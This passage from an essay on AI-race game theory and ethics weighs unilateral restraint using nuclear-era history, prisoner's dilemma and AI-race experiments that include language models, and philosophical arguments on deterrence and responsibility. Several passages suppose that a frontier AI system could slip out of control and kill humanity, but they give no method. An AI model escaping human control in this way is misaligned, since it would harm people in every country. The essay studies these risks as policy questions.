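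In most of these cases, the state could risk restraint because it had other options. Kennedy could still test underground, Nixon had nuclear and chemical weapons, and China had enough missiles to make an attack very dangerous, but Ukraine had nothing comparable. Oppenheimer's committee also relied on the American stock of atomic bombs when it argued for restraint in 1949.

### Cases with a large winner's advantage

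In the models discussed earlier, restraint against a racing rival is easiest to justify when the winner's advantage is small. It was small in most of these cases, largely because of nuclear deterrence. A Soviet monopoly on biological weapons was of little use against a country that could retaliate with hydrogen bombs. The superpowers' thousands of extra warheads gave them little power over China once a few Chinese missiles were likely to survive an attack. Better designs from another year of tests would not have let either superpower disarm the other. Russia had a larger advantage to gain over Ukraine, but Ukraine was not in a race, since Russia already had thousands of weapons that it fully controlled.

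The race to build the first atomic bomb is a better match for a race to superintelligence, because its participants believed that whoever finished first might win a world war. No country held back while knowing a rival was building a bomb. Germany held back only because it thought nobody could finish one in time to affect the war, and it lost the war before the first test.

The four years after 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, offer some evidence of what it was like to be behind, although the Soviet Union was behind because it could not go faster, not because it held back. Even with a rival that had already used the weapon twice, it tightened its control over eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and finished its own bomb. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs and no sure way to deliver enough of them to defeat so large a country. Its four-year lead did not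 give it the power to stop the Soviet Union from catching up, while people who fear losing a race to superintelligence expect the winner to have that power.

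## Can anyone choose against their incentives?

Most of the states in the previous section gave up little by holding back, so their record doesn't show whether anyone will hold back when it means giving up something substantial. In a laboratory, researchers can set how much people give up by holding back and watch what they do. They began doing this with the prisoner's dilemma before the game was named.

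### A hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950 Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether players would learn to reach an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they persuaded two colleagues to play the same game a hundred times in a row. The players could communicate only through their moves. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in pennies (the first player's come first):

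| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First player defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

In any round, each player would earn more by defecting, whatever the other did. If both had always defected, the first player would have ended with nothing and the second with 50 cents, compared with 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a student project, counts 68 cooperative moves by the first player and 78 by the second. These counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14.

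The first player resented earning less and defected now and then. The second, who called him a "shiftless individual" in a log of the game, would punish him by defecting in the next round. They cooperated from round 83 to round 98, but the first player defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the theory that players choose equilibrium moves. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested adding a principle that people split the difference. The mathematician John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed. In a comment that Roth quotes in full, he pointed out that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can react to the other. Always defecting was still the only exact equilibrium. But if both players used the grim trigger described earlier, they would be very close to an equilibrium,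 and in a game with no known end they would be in one. Nash was struck by how much money the two had wasted. The RAND players may therefore have been pursuing their own interests over a hundred rounds, but rather clumsily.

A game that strangers play only once is a harder test, because nobody can retaliate, but many people still cooperate. The economist David Sally reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992, some with repeated rounds, and found an average cooperation rate of about 47 per cent. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with more than 3,500 participants, to find out why the rate varies so much. In one-shot games, risk best explained the variation, meaning what a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects. In games with a fixed number of rounds, the best explanation was temptation, which is what a player gains by defecting against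 someone who cooperates.

State A in the test case faces what Mengel calls risk, since it would be holding back alone. Mengel concluded that reducing this risk is a more promising policy than reducing temptation. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) varied the two separately in one-shot games and found instead that temptation had the largest effect and risk had no significant effect. Temptation also made people expect less cooperation from others. Mengel compared studies that may have differed in other ways, so the later work is better evidence of cause, though it is a single experiment. Both found that people cooperate less when cooperation pays worse, so material incentives do influence them, but these findings do not settle what everyone does.

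### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in every round. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

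Only winners could suffer for taking risks. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. One who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If each player stuck to one course throughout an average race of nine rounds, a player could expect these earnings:

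| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Player Unsafe, rival Safe | Player Safe, rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between Safe and Unsafe is a stag hunt, in which each player does best if both choose Safe but is better off choosing Unsafe if the rival does.

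The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they weren't. A test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict their choices. At 90 per cent, two Safe players could expect more than eight times as much as two Unsafe ones, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Many of them acted against their material incentives, but they did so by racing when they would have done better to hold back.

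The rival's last move seemed to matter more. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That figure comes from an unplanned analysis, and in the planned regression the effect was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices mainly after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and that result was significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated association was in the opposite direction.

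Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, humans 56 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. A computer sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. The humans used all eleven, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. Pham and colleagues also report that, if successful strategies spread through a population, theory predicts 99 per cent Unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. The human players' choices changed much less with the level of risk.

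*GT-HarmBench* found an even wider spread when it gave 15 models written scenarios with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative move 98 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2 per cent of the time. Payoffs alone cannot explain the difference, because the models faced the same ones. Some of the variation may come from confusion, since a smaller model that Pham and colleagues tested recited the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to work out how a move changed the race.

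Little of this carries over directly to states. The participants were anonymous individuals who could win a few pounds, and nobody would remember what they had done. The setback affected only the winner, whereas loss of control would affect everybody. In the 90 per cent group, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe could do best by staying half a step behind and letting the rival take the risk, but staying behind would not protect a country if the danger were shared.

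Groups generally compete harder than individuals in games of this type, according to a 2003 review of 130 comparisons by Tim Wildschut and colleagues. Balliet and Van Lange pooled 212 results on trust and found that it predicts cooperation less well between groups than between individuals. The experiments show that people can act against their material incentives, but probably overstate how easily two governments could trust each other.

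### Two meanings of "incentive"

People who cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma take home less money than they could have. Whether they chose against their incentives depends on what "incentives" means.

Suppose the numbers in the first section's prisoner's dilemma are dollars, and a player values each dollar the other player gets at a fraction $a$ of a dollar of her own. If the other player cooperates, she values cooperating at $3 + 3a$ and defecting at $4 + a$. If the other defects, the values are $1 + 4a$ and $2 + 2a$. Once $a$ is more than a half, she does better by her own values to cooperate in both cases, so what is a prisoner's dilemma in dollars is a harmony game in terms of what she cares about.

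If an incentive is anything that moves a person to act, then a player's concern for the other player is an incentive, and so was Rotblat's conscience when he left Los Alamos. Nobody can then act against their incentives, but only by definition. The claim that incentives decide what states do becomes empty, and A's leaders could not use it to decide whether to build.

If "incentives" means material gain and security, evidence could refute the claim that no one can choose against their incentives. Defenders of racing usually need this narrower meaning to predict that a nation will build frontier AI. If the nation holds back, they can't defend the prediction by switching to the broader meaning.

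Britain's campaign against the slave trade is probably the best-documented case of a great power acting against its material interest for a long time. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, when Britain carried more captives across the Atlantic than any other country, and Portugal, Spain and France went on trading. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in it. Seymour Drescher showed in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament acted, contrary to the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain gave up slavery only once it was no longer profitable.

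Britain's campaign against the slave trade refutes the claim that states always follow material gain. It is weaker evidence that states will restrain themselves when their security is at stake, because the Royal Navy controlled the seas after 1805 and no rival could use the slave trade to conquer Britain.

### Situations with one way out

In some situations the difference between the two meanings hardly matters, because anyone who ignores material incentives is soon ruined. Spiro Latsis, a philosopher of economics, called these single-exit situations in "Situational Determinism in Economics" (1972). His example was a firm in a perfectly competitive market, such as one wheat farm among thousands. A farmer who asks more than the market price sells nothing, and one who produces at a loss for long goes bankrupt. Only one course keeps the farm in business, so an economist can predict what the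 farmer will do without knowing whether he is greedy or generous.

Latsis objected to economists applying this method to markets with only a few sellers. A firm in such a market may be able to survive by any of several courses of action, and the best one depends on what its rivals do. To explain the firm's choice, an economist has to look at how its managers decide. Frontier AI, with two main states and a handful of leading companies, looks much more like this kind of market than like wheat farming.

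Arnold Wolfers, a scholar of international relations, had made a similar point about states in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). If a house is on fire, very different people will run for the exits, and we don't need to study their minds to understand why. If the house is merely too warm, some will open a window, some will go outside and others will stay where they are, and we need to know something about them to explain their choices.

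Everybody in Wolfers's burning house can see the flames and knows that it is safer outside. Leaders in an AI race disagree about what the danger is. Some think it is falling behind, and others think it is the system they are racing to build. Lilienthal's commission split in a similar way over the hydrogen bomb, although all five members accepted that the Soviet Union could build one. Their split shows that the decision depended on their judgement and values as well as the facts they shared. It doesn't prove that more than one course was survivable, because some of the five may have been wrong.

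Rational choice theory explains behaviour by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends. "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994), by Debra Satz and John Ferejohn, argues that the theory works best where the situation severely limits what people can do. It explains firms in competitive markets better than it explains consumers, and parties that must win elections better than voters. A party loses power if it ignores the electorate, while a voter can vote for eccentric reasons without losing anything. The theory's successes therefore come more from the limits of the situation than from any discovery about how people think, and they are not evidence that choices are always so limited.

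How much choice someone has is a matter of degree. The owner of the fish farm described earlier, who keeps his filter on, earns 600 dollars a month if 100 other farms have switched theirs off, and 50 dollars if 650 have. He has a choice in both cases, but much less of one in the second. Similarly, a state's choice depends on how much it can lose and still recover, and how quickly the loss would come. A start-up that will run out of money in six months may have almost no choice, while a large, nuclear-armed state has far more, unless falling a few months behind in AI would leave it helpless.

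### Four accounts of rational restraint

A state may be able to hold back and still be foolish to do so. Four writers have argued that restraint can be rational even when it looks like a sacrifice, and each argument has met a serious objection.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you miserable, you act from sympathy when you help, because helping also relieves you. If it makes you no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to stop it, you act from commitment. A person acts from commitment when she knowingly chooses something that will leave her worse off than another option would, and Sen thought that a theory with no room for this describes people as fools.

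He had already applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. If both players act as if they were in a stag hunt, each gets 3 rather than 2 in their real payoffs. But a player who acts this way will build if its rival builds, so this form of commitment does not help A in the test case. A would need a commitment that doesn't depend on what B does, such as a refusal to build any system it cannot control.

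The philosopher Philip Pettit objected in 2005 that it is hard to understand how anyone could act on goals other than their own. If A's leaders care enough about not building the system to refuse, refusing is one of their goals and belongs in their payoffs. Commitment then only changes which game they are playing. Sen gives an example that is hard to explain this way. A guest who would like the most comfortable chair may decline to take it, yet be pleased if the host leads him to it. Since he is pleased to sit there, his goal cannot just be to sit elsewhere. He is following a rule about what he may choose. A government might similarly refuse to create a dangerous system and yet be relieved when an ally has one. It is hard to call that irrational, but Sen's account does not settle how much a state should be willing to lose for such a rule.

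In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished political from moral solutions to the prisoner's dilemma. Political solutions change the situation, for example by punishing those who defect. Moral solutions change the people, who might become trustworthy and keep a promise to cooperate, or become reluctant to profit from other people's efforts without contributing. They might also become Kantians, who do only what they could rationally want everyone to do, or come to care more about others.

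Only some of these motives would lead A to hold back. B has promised nothing, so A has no bargain to keep, and B is not holding back, so A would not be free-riding if it went ahead. A Kantian might hold back anyway. An altruist would first ask whether A's restraint helps anyone, which is close to asking whether it is right.

The main difficulty is that moral motives can also create the dilemma. Parfit showed that if each parent gives priority to their own children, all the children can end up worse off than if no parent had. Governments think they owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners, and many people agree. Two conscientious governments could therefore race each other out of duty and bring disaster on both populations. Parfit thought that people should revise such duties when following them makes everyone do worse by the duties' own standard. That is a good reason for both governments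 to stop together, but it leaves open what one government should do if the other hasn't revised its duties.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to derive restraint from self-interest alone. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits her most. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating, and defects against everyone else. People can partly tell which disposition others have, so constrained maximisers get chances to cooperate that straightforward maximisers miss.

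Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let $p$ be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and $q$ the chance that a cheat fools one of them. With the payoffs from the first section's prisoner's dilemma, treated here as amounts, a constrained maximiser gains 1 over mutual defection whenever she meets her own kind and both recognise it, and loses 1 whenever a cheat fools her. A cheat gains 2 from each victim. The constrained disposition pays better when

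$$rp - (1-r)q > 2rq, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

Honest players must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times as often if only a tenth is. Verification would help by raising $p$ and lowering $q$, but secret data centres would lower $p$ and raise $q$.

Critics, including Parfit, replied that Gauthier had shown at most that having the disposition is advantageous, not that acting on it is rational. Once the other side has cooperated, cheating is still more advantageous than cooperating, and seeming constrained without being so would be best of all. Even if Gauthier has an answer, his constrained maximiser defects against anyone she expects to defect, so she would advise A to build.

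Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, introduced readers of Scientific American to the game in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). A month later he proposed what he called superrationality, the idea that two perfect reasoners facing exactly the same problem will reach the same answer. So they will either both cooperate or both defect, and since both prefer mutual cooperation, each should cooperate.

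The argument doesn't require A and B to be exactly alike. If $c$ is the chance that B makes the same choice as A, holding back is worth $3c + (1-c)$ to A and building is worth $2c + 4(1-c)$. Holding back is better when $c$ is above 75 per cent. A critic will object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, and that A gets more by building whatever B does, even if their choices are correlated. Philosophers still disagree about whether a choice can be rational because of what it indicates as well as what it causes.

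Even people who accept the argument face a problem, because it requires rivals to reason alike. Hofstadter invited 20 friends to play a one-shot version, in which each person made a single choice that counted against all the others. Fourteen defected and earned 43 dollars each, and six cooperated and earned 15 each. If all had cooperated, each would have earned 57. Hofstadter had chosen the players partly because he thought they would reason well, yet two picked at random would have made the same choice only 56 per cent of the time. Two governments with different political systems and different information seem even less likely to choose alike. In the test case, A can already see that B is building, so it can no longer hope that B has reasoned its way to restraint.

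### A disposition that rivals can see

Gauthier's argument works only if others can recognise a constrained maximiser, and he says little about how they would. Aristotle and his followers offer a better starting point. For them, a virtue is a settled disposition to feel and act well, acquired by practice. An honest shopkeeper deals fairly in large matters and small ones, even when he thinks nobody is checking, without working out each time whether cheating would pay. His customers can learn what he is like from years of dealings, and that record would be expensive for a cheat to imitate.

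Such a disposition may change a rival's best reply. Suppose B is in a stag hunt and is building because it fears that A will. With the payoffs given earlier, again treated as amounts, B does better to hold back if it thinks A is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If A's record raises B's estimate from 30 to 60 per cent, B should stop building, even though A has made no offer or threat.

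If B is in a prisoner's dilemma and the game is played only once, the same knowledge makes things worse for A, because B can get a payoff of 4 by building alone if it is certain that A will never build. When the game repeats, A does better to be known as a state that prefers restraint but will resume building if a rival exploits it. Aristotle would not have counted unlimited forbearance as a virtue either, since he thought that even a good-tempered person should be angry at the right people and for the right length of time.

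There is some evidence that people can read each other's dispositions. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then asked each to predict what the others would do. Participants whose partners expected them to defect did so more than half the time, about twice the overall rate. The AI race experiment offers weaker evidence of stable differences between people. Participants who chose Unsafe first tended to choose it more often later, but the link was no longer clearly significant once Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for how the race had gone.

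### Can a state have a character?

A state can't sit down with its rival as a person could, because it consists of ministers, officials, generals, legislators and voters who want different things. Even if each of them has a stable view, the state as a whole may not. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to stop building frontier AI, and agree that the state should stop only if the danger is serious and the rival would stop too.

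| | Is the danger serious? | Would the rival follow? | Should we stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | yes | yes | yes |
| Second minister | yes | no | no |
| Third minister | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the ministers think the danger is serious, and most think the rival would stop too, yet most vote against stopping. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group in this position can still act consistently if it adopts procedures for doing so. The ministers could agree to vote only on the two questions of fact and treat the results as binding. On this view, a state's character lies more in its laws and procedures than in anyone's feelings.

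Procedures can outlast the people who set them up. Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade for sixty years under governments of both main parties. Kaufmann and Pape traced this to domestic pressure. Religious reformers wanted to rid their country of a sin, and governments with narrow majorities needed their votes. Domestic pressure can keep leaders from abandoning restraint, although they often describe it as forcing them to race, as it helped to force Truman. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992, under presidents who disagreed about much else. A rival can also observe a law or an election result more easily than a president's intentions.

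Even a state with a steady disposition may not get credit for it. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that governments attribute behaviour they dislike to an adversary's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. American officials explained Gorbachev's halt this way when they said the Soviets had simply finished their tests, and Sakharov expected that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a weakness. If Mercer is right, A would gain a reputation for aggression much more easily than one for restraint.

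Other political scientists have since found more evidence that states have reputations, meaning that their past conduct affects what rivals expect. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported in 2015 that countries that had recently backed down in a dispute were more likely to face another challenge. This offers A little reassurance, because B might see A's restraint as backing down.

A state's restraint is harder to explain away if it continues when the state is ahead, when it requires a large sacrifice, and when leaders have obvious excuses to abandon it. The state would have to show such restraint several times before a suspicious rival took notice. Britain had decades to show that it meant to end the slave trade, but B would have only a few years of A's conduct in frontier AI to judge by, and A spent most of those years building frontier systems.

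## Is it right to hold back if rivals will build anyway?

A government that is able and willing to hold back may still be wrong to do so. If a rival then built a system that killed everyone, or that let the rival rule everyone, the first country's citizens could fairly ask why their leaders had stood aside. In the 1980s, philosophers debated the similar question of whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own.

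### Counting the dead

In "Missiles and Morals" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 1982), the philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons because keeping them could be expected to cause more harm. He compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely one after American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union fires. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), Lackey recalls his estimate that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

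If lives are what matters, deterrence is then the better policy only if war under it is less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack on a disarmed United States. Lackey did not believe the difference was that large. If a disarmed United States had a 30 per cent chance of being attacked over some period, for example, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2 per cent. Even if a Soviet attack on a disarmed United States were certain, deterrence would be the worse policy if its own risk of war were above about 6.7 per cent.

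Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin replied in the same journal in 1983. Kavka, in "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament", thought that a disarmed United States would run a much greater risk than Lackey allowed. Hardin, in "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament", considered mutual disarmament, which Lackey's two-way comparison leaves out. Lackey answered them in "Disarmament Revisited" the same year.

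Kavka had already proposed a different way to choose. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of nuclear war, he argued, or for how bad it would be compared with Soviet domination. People can only rank these things. In that position, he thought, it is rational to pick whichever policy has the smallest chance of ending in any disaster, even if its disaster would be the worse one. Some invented figures show how this differs from Lackey's method:

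| | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of Soviet domination | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Unilateral disarmament | 1% | 25% | 26% |

Kavka's principle favours deterrence, which carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster, against 26 per cent for disarmament. But disarmament makes war 9 percentage points less likely and domination 24 points more likely, so somebody who weighs each disaster by how bad it is would disarm if war were more than about 2.7 times as bad as domination.

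In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) thought nuclear war was far worse than Soviet domination, because it might end the human race and so prevent every later generation from existing. He also thought domination was less likely than people feared. A Soviet threat would probably drive the United States to rearm and frighten other countries into arming too, and the Soviet Union would then struggle to control a huge country united against it. Against Kavka, he pointed out that ranking the two larger risks doesn't show which policy has the smaller total risk. That also requires comparing the two smaller risks in the table, the chance of war after disarmament and the chance of domination under deterrence.

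McMahan acknowledges that this doesn't make disarmament the best policy, since a third option could be better than both. He mentions a minimal arsenal that deters only nuclear attack. James Sterba describes another option, in which a country makes no nuclear threats for now but keeps a force that could survive a first strike, in case conditions get worse. The equivalent in the AI race would be for A to stop training larger systems but keep its chips and engineers together.

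The point that most favoured nuclear disarmament does not apply to AI. Either country could rule out a two-sided nuclear war by scrapping its own arsenal, but control of AI can be lost even if only one country builds it. If A stops and B carries on, the worst outcome is still possible and may be almost as likely as before. Restraint on AI therefore has nothing like Lackey's fifteen-to-one advantage, unless it makes B's system much safer or persuades B to stop.

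### Forbidden whatever the rival does

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that it is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people, and that Western deterrence relied on a threat to destroy Soviet cities. A president might privately decide never to carry out the threat, but they argued that the policy could not be a bluff when thousands of officers stood ready to execute it and voters supported it. They concluded that the West had to give up its deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own and came to dominate the West. They thought no one should settle the matter by estimating harms. They also denied that nuclear war and lost freedom could be measured on a single scale, which would make both Lackey's calculation and one reaching the opposite conclusion impossible.

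Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) disputes the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. His example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps create enough fallout to destroy the human race, even though it would also punish the leaders who attacked and keep them from dominating the world. But if the intention deters the attack, nobody retaliates and nobody dies. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, at least when the danger is enormous and the threat will very probably succeed. He adds that a fully rational and good person could not form such an intention, because she would know she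 had conclusive reasons not to act on it.

Other philosophers objected that not every use of a nuclear weapon is a massacre. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), accepts that a country might legitimately use one against a submarine or an incoming missile, and McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, makes a similar point about limited strikes on remote military bases. On this view, the absolute rule forbids some uses and threats but leaves open whether a country may own the weapons. A comparable rule for AI would forbid a government from building systems it cannot control but allow it to build others.

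Such a rule would need a different justification, though, because nobody who builds frontier AI intends to kill anyone, and any harm would be accidental. Kavka's defence of deterrence doesn't transfer to AI either. A nuclear threat that works is never carried out, whereas A has to build a frontier system to gain any advantage from it, and building it creates the danger.

The argument Lackey turned to in 1985 applies much better to AI. He asked what right a country had to impose the risk of nuclear war on people who had not agreed to it. By his count, the five countries that practised deterrence held 33 per cent of the world's population. Everyone else bore the risk of fallout and nuclear winter, and could impose no such risk in return. Similarly, only a few countries are building frontier AI, but losing control of it would kill people in every country.

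Kavka thought arguments of this type are too strict. A quarantine harms the people it confines, and cars endanger people who never drive, yet most of us accept both because the benefits to others are large enough. He added that someone who finds dynamite about to explode in a room may throw it out of the window, even though it could hurt a passer-by, and has a stronger case for doing so if their family is in the room.

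But the person in the room did not make the dynamite. If A would add to the total danger by building, it is asking people in other countries to accept a greater chance of death so that A does not come second, and it is hard to see why they should. If A would lower the danger by building more carefully than B and finishing first, the same people might want A to build. So this argument also depends on how A's decision changes the risk.

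The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of why leaders should care about this in "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture he delivered in Munich in January 1919. He contrasted an ethic of conviction with an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the first does what is right and leaves the result to God, while someone who follows the second answers for the foreseeable results, including how other people respond. Weber said that a politician who refuses to resist evil by force is responsible for its victory.

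One of Weber's examples was a case of acting alone. After Germany's defeat, some Germans wanted to publish their government's papers on how the war began, whatever other governments did, because they believed honesty required it. Weber replied that a one-sided confession would serve the truth badly, since the other side would exploit it. He thought only an impartial inquiry into every government's papers would help.

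Weber's ethic of responsibility makes A's leaders answerable for what their own system does as well as for what B does if they stop. A minister who considers the danger of coming second but ignores the danger of losing control is not following it, so the ethic is not simply an argument for building. Weber also thought that more than results mattered. He admired the mature politician who feels responsible for consequences and still, at some point, says that he can go no further.

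### "If I don't, someone else will"

A leader who expects B to build may feel that holding back won't change the result. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says somebody else would take the job if he turned it down.

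If someone else would do the same work equally well and at the same time, refusing to do it saves nobody. Anyone who judges acts only by their results has to accept the excuse that it would happen anyway. To reject it, one has to think it matters who does the harm, as Alexander Solzhenitsyn did when he said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos probably did not delay the atomic bomb, and many people still think he was right to leave. Glover was wary of this view because it can turn into a concern for keeping one's own hands clean while other people suffer just as much.

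Glover's main target was people who accept the excuse too quickly. In his best-known example, a hundred hungry villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each steal one bowl. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. If imperceptible harms don't matter morally, nobody has done anything wrong. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. The same reasoning applies if ten AI companies each say that their own effect on the race is too small to matter.

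The excuse also requires that somebody else *will* do it, and often people can justifiably say only that somebody probably will. If the chance is 90 per cent, refusing removes a tenth of the expected harm, which is still a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe. The outcome must also be the same in every respect that matters. If B would finish two years later without A in the race, A's decision to build takes away two years in which somebody might have learned how to control such systems.

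A state's decision also changes what other states think they may do. McMahan observed that nothing in the arguments for a nuclear deterrent is peculiar to the United States, so any country can use them, and that a country which gave up its arsenal would be giving others evidence that having one is dangerous. A state that arms can also frighten others into arming. By his account, China armed itself because it feared the United States and the Soviet Union, India partly because it feared China, and Pakistan because it feared India. Each could say that its rivals would have the bomb whatever it did, but each gave the next country a reason to want one. Likewise, if country B is building frontier AI because country A is, A's leaders cannot use B's programme as an excuse for their own.

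The excuse that someone else will do it anyway is strongest when that someone would do more harm. Bernard Williams invented such a case two years before Glover's paper. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he declines, it will go to a rival who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George ought to take the job and work slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's convictions as just one more item to weigh and leaves him no life of his own. That objection is serious for a private person, but it carries less weight for a president, who holds office to protect other people and can't ask them to die for his integrity.

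### Spending a lead and dropping out

In a 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing only for himself, separates two kinds of unilateral restraint. A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down and work on safety without losing first place, which he calls "burning a lead". A developer can also slow down or stop knowing that it will fall behind, which he calls "dropping out of the race".

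Neither kind needs anyone else's consent or an international authority with the power to stop everybody. Carlsmith worries a good deal about what such an authority might do. But a lead provides only limited time. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with half of A's computing power would catch up with a paused A in eight months, and a rival with a tenth of it in a little over two years. The gap would close more slowly if a pause left researchers with fewer chips for experiments, and faster if AI systems took over more of the research. And if everybody races to gain a lead that they can later use for safety, nobody may end up with much of a lead.

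Delay could also mean many deaths that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. About 60 million people die every year, roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as pandemics or nuclear war, at around 0.1 per cent. He argues that even if a safe system would end both these deaths and that risk, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of losing control by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of safety work to achieve that easily. Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today, would allow a delay of a few years at most. On either view, a state with a comfortable lead has good reason to use some of it for safety work.

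Dropping out is harder to defend, but Carlsmith lists several reasons a developer might do it. Continuing may be too dangerous. The developer may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another will, which is Solzhenitsyn's reason on a larger scale. It may hope to ease the pressure on its rivals. Or it may want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow, even if it doesn't expect them to. A company that pledges to stop at a certain level of danger is also promising to drop out if its rivals have made no such pledge.

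The second and fourth of these reasons hold even if B ignores A's restraint. The other two depend on how dangerous A's own system would be and how B would respond, and Carlsmith offers some figures we can use to calculate how much.

### Fifty, sixty and ten

In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence and its rival does not, 60 per cent if the rival builds it first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If humanity survives, whoever built the system shapes the world order. If neither rushed, the order is something in between.

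When the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so each side may well prefer to wait if the other does, as in the stag hunt. When the rival is certain to rush, building first is better on both counts, because 50 is less than 60 and you would rather shape the world yourself. Carlsmith leaves the example there, but real governments are seldom certain. Let $r$ be the chance that A's restraint brings B along. The following is arithmetic on his numbers, not a calculation that he makes. If A holds back, the risk of extinction in percentage points is

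$$10r + 60(1 - r) = 60 - 50r,$$

which equals 50 when $r$ is 0.2. Judged by extinction alone, A should hold back if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that B will follow.

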